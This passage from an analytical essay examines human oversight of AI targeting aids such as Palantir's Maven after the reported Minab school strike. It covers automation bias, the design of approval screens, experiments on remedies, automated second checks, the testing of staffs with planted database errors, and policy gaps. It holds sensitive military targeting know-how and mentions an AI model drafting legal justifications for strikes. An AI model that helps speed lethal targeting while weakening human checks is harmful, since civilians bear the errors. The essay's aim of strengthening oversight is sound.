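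Learning from feedback can also make a system worse. Pfaff retells an account of prehistoric Natufian hunters in the eastern Mediterranean who decided to kill only male gazelles, preferring the largest. The smaller males that survived fathered smaller offspring, until the herd was no longer a good source of food. The hunters had adapted to what they could see, which was the size of each catch. A targeting staff that retrains its classifier on mislabelled strike reports makes the same mistake. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven can review damage reports after an attack, so an error in a report might spread without anyone reading the report.

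### Starting from the work

*Cognitive work analysis* is a method for designing tools and teams around the demands of the work. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at the Risø laboratory in Denmark laid its foundations while studying hazardous workplaces such as power plants, and Kim Vicente set it out in *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999). Analysts begin with the purposes of the work and the constraints that apply no matter who does it, such as physical limits and laws. Next they study the tasks, the possible strategies, how people and machines might share the work, and the skills people need. They decide what to display and what to automate only after these steps. A designer who started from the existing procedure would copy its gaps, such as a target report with no entry for doubt about what the object is.

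According to the Lieber Institute, a systems engineer had suggested that the display used on the Vincennes show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so that operators would not have to compare readings themselves, but the designers did not adopt the idea. Designers who started from the captain's need to find out whether an aircraft was attacking would have had a strong reason to include it.

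*Designing Teams for First-of-a-Kind, Complex Systems* (2003) describes how Neelam Naikar and colleagues used the method to design the crew for an Australian surveillance aircraft before the aircraft existed. Their work shows that the method suits military teams, but it doesn't establish that crews designed this way make fewer mistakes.

For the suspected launcher, the purposes are to protect the division's bridges and depots, spare the people in the farmhouse and avoid wasting rockets. The constraints include a launcher that may drive off, images that go out of date, a drone that can watch only one place at a time, and a legal duty to make feasible checks. The commander therefore needs to know how good the evidence is and whether anyone can improve it before the launcher leaves. Software can compare times and positions and calculate how long a sighting remains valid. It should not choose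 between two conflicting records without alerting anyone.

The approval screen matters more as the steps after it become automatic. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once a person approves a target, parts of Palantir's platform can complete the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet.

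Maven's map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. A school that the database lists as a naval base would presumably be yellow. The colour would not reveal that the entry was years old. A screen based on the analysis above would show the commander something like this at 14:43, if a classifier had made the first identification:

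| Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Source | A classifier and two analysts say "launcher". One radio intercept, accurate to 800 metres, supports them. |
| Age | The drone image is 12 minutes old. The map entry for the farmhouse is four years old. |
| Conflicting records | One analyst thought at first that the vehicle was a fuel tanker. |
| Not checked | Whether farm vehicles use the orchard, and who is in the farmhouse now. |
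| Time left | The sighting is valid until 15:01. Another drone pass takes 11 minutes. |

The sighting expires in 18 minutes and another pass takes 11, so the commander can ask for another look at the farmhouse and still have time to attack. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" would hide that option.

The screen should also show which text a machine wrote. Livingstone reports that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes when it was part of Maven. A lawyer who edits such a draft may never form an independent view of the case.

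Saving a copy of the screen would help with a problem Pfaff raises about accountability. Commanders may avoid systems they can't understand if they are held responsible for everything they should have known, but holding them responsible only for what they could have known means people can use a machine's opacity to excuse human failure. With a copy, an inquiry could see what information the commander had and which gaps in it were shown on the screen.

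Telling commanders that data is old may not be enough. They reportedly set aside such alerts before the Minab strike, and people soon stop noticing a warning that appears beside most targets. The software could instead hold back every fixed site without a recent image until a named person released it and gave a reason. The commander would then have to accept a shorter target list on the first day.

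### Do the remedies work?

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in pictures of meals. Some received AI advice with a simple explanation. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, asking for it or waiting for it. As a group, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a busy staff might try to bypass them.

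An initial answer is not enough by itself. Participants in the robot experiment also answered first, but with no evidence to check, they usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

If reviewers in the headquarters with 5,000 daily nominations spent one minute on each nomination recording their own answer before seeing the aid's, this would take 5,000 of their 14,400 available minutes. Doing this for a random 5 per cent of cases would take about four hours a day. The sample would protect few individual targeting decisions, but it would show how often reviewers and the aid disagree when neither has influenced the other.

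**A second reviewer.** In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared pairs with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Both members of a pair worked with the same automation. Two reviewers who open the same target file are in a similar position, so the second should start from a different source, such as a new image, and should not see the first reviewer's answer.

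**Displayed uncertainty.** John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence. The group with the display stalled less often and was more likely to reverse its response when the aid was wrong. This is encouraging because the participants were professionals under time pressure. But the display helps only if confidence falls when the aid is likely to be wrong, and confidence in the Minab target reportedly stayed high throughout.

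In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made the participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate than a display of the AI's confidence did. Explanations also made the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* less averse to recommendations, so they face the same risk of accepting wrong ones. An explanation is more useful if it gives the analyst something to check.

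Training seems to help people question what a machine reports, but it does less to make them search for what the machine has missed. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) let half of 24 participants experience failures of a diagnostic aid while they learned to run a simulated plant. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In Skitka's study, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag). An army could give analysts practice at searching by assigning them a few unflagged images each shift, though most of those images would contain nothing.

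These experiments were small or used tasks unlike targeting, and none tested several remedies together. A calibrated display of uncertainty and practice with the aid's real failures are the easiest to try. A second review using a different source is harder to arrange, but it is the only remedy here that could catch a mistake in the database.

### A second automated check

Palantir built new tools after the Minab attack became public. Hindustan Times, citing a source who spoke to Bloomberg, reports that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. By November 2026 the company was emphasising civilian protection, the theme of Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). No published results show how many bad targets the tools find.

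Whether the tools would have found the school depends on what they can read. The target file alone would not reveal a school if every entry in it listed the site as a naval base. If the tools can also search analysts' notes in unconnected systems, recent satellite images and local business listings, they have evidence the original reviewers lacked. The source's description mentions only the underlying intelligence, so it is unclear whether the tools can search this other material.

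Suppose 50 of 1,000 records for fixed sites are wrong. A tool that reads only the file finds 10 of them, while a tool with new images and public listings finds 40. If the second tool also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct records, people have 135 cases to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 67.5 hours, while checking every site would take 500. Even the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team could do it in six 12-hour shifts. The tool would still miss ten wrong records, and staff might trust those records more because the tool had passed them.

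The tool should also run on every fixed site. The pixel-by-pixel image comparison that Albergotti describes would normally have run only after a human reviewer noticed something odd, so it was least likely to run on the targets that everyone was wrongly confident about. Since Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data, the military would also have to name the person who must act on the tool's flags.

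### Testing a staff with its aids

A realistic test would use a staff that normally works together, including its lawyer, and give it the number of cases it would face in war. Organisers would plant errors in a copy of the database and record who noticed them. The errors should differ in kind:

- a tanker that looks like a launcher
- a military building that has become a clinic
- one vehicle with two positions
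- two reports that seem independent but come from the same informant

Some staffs would use the aid and others would not, but all would have the same sensors and number of people. Each group would work at both a slow and a fast tempo, to separate the effect of the software from that of time pressure. Organisers would count the planted errors that nobody caught before approval, the real targets missed and the time taken. They would also need many cases, because if one staff catches 12 of 20 planted errors and another catches 8, chance could easily explain the difference.

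A staff that expects one planted error in every 20 files will stay more alert than it would in a war, when months might pass between errors. Rarer errors would be more realistic but require a longer exercise. A unit could spread the test over a year of ordinary training, if someone kept a list of the planted errors and removed them all afterwards.

To be useful, a log of overrides should record what the screen showed, which sources the operator opened, how long they looked, their answer and what later evidence revealed. The final yes or no alone cannot distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Logs also need protection from misuse, because operators who expect punishment for slow answers will stop opening sources.

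### Current practice and commitments

The US military has some of these elements. Its exercises use real units, the Air Force's planning trials compared people with software, and Maven's developers work closely with users. heise online's *Palantir* quotes an account of users giving "very aggressive" feedback on how badly the system performed, which developers then use to revise it. This is a good way to find faults that users can see, but users won't report a wrong record that looks right to them. No published US test of Maven has planted database errors and measured how many reached approval, though classified tests may have done so.

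The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, including against opponents who adapt, but doesn't require it for software that only recommends targets. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* calls the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink by about half. According to heise online, in January 2026 he called for a review of existing processes to speed up AI adoption.

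The Pentagon had been building some of the organisation that such testing needs. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools for that purpose, and the department hired about 166 people for this work, according to Lawfare. They would have been well suited to a test team because they knew what a clinic or a school looks like in a target file. Hegseth's later cuts removed much of that expertise.

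A serious failure in use does not force a new test either. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. It says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Pausing the whole system could leave troops without support during a war, but a narrower rule could suspend only strikes on fixed sites with old records.

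International commitments are broader and weaker. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which is not legally binding, says states should train personnel who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to mitigate automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, however, training left errors of omission unchanged. The declaration also calls for testing throughout a system's life, but it sets no pass mark and does not require tests to include the staff.

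Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of principles that included testing and training. The United States and China did not sign.

The United Nations discusses autonomous weapons and other military AI separately. General Assembly Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, covers the whole life of a military AI system, including testing, but asked states for views on areas other than autonomous weapons. In the Lieber Institute's essay, Mitt Regan regrets this separation, because experience with one kind of system could help with the other. Both may run the same classifier, and a test of either would need the same planted tankers.
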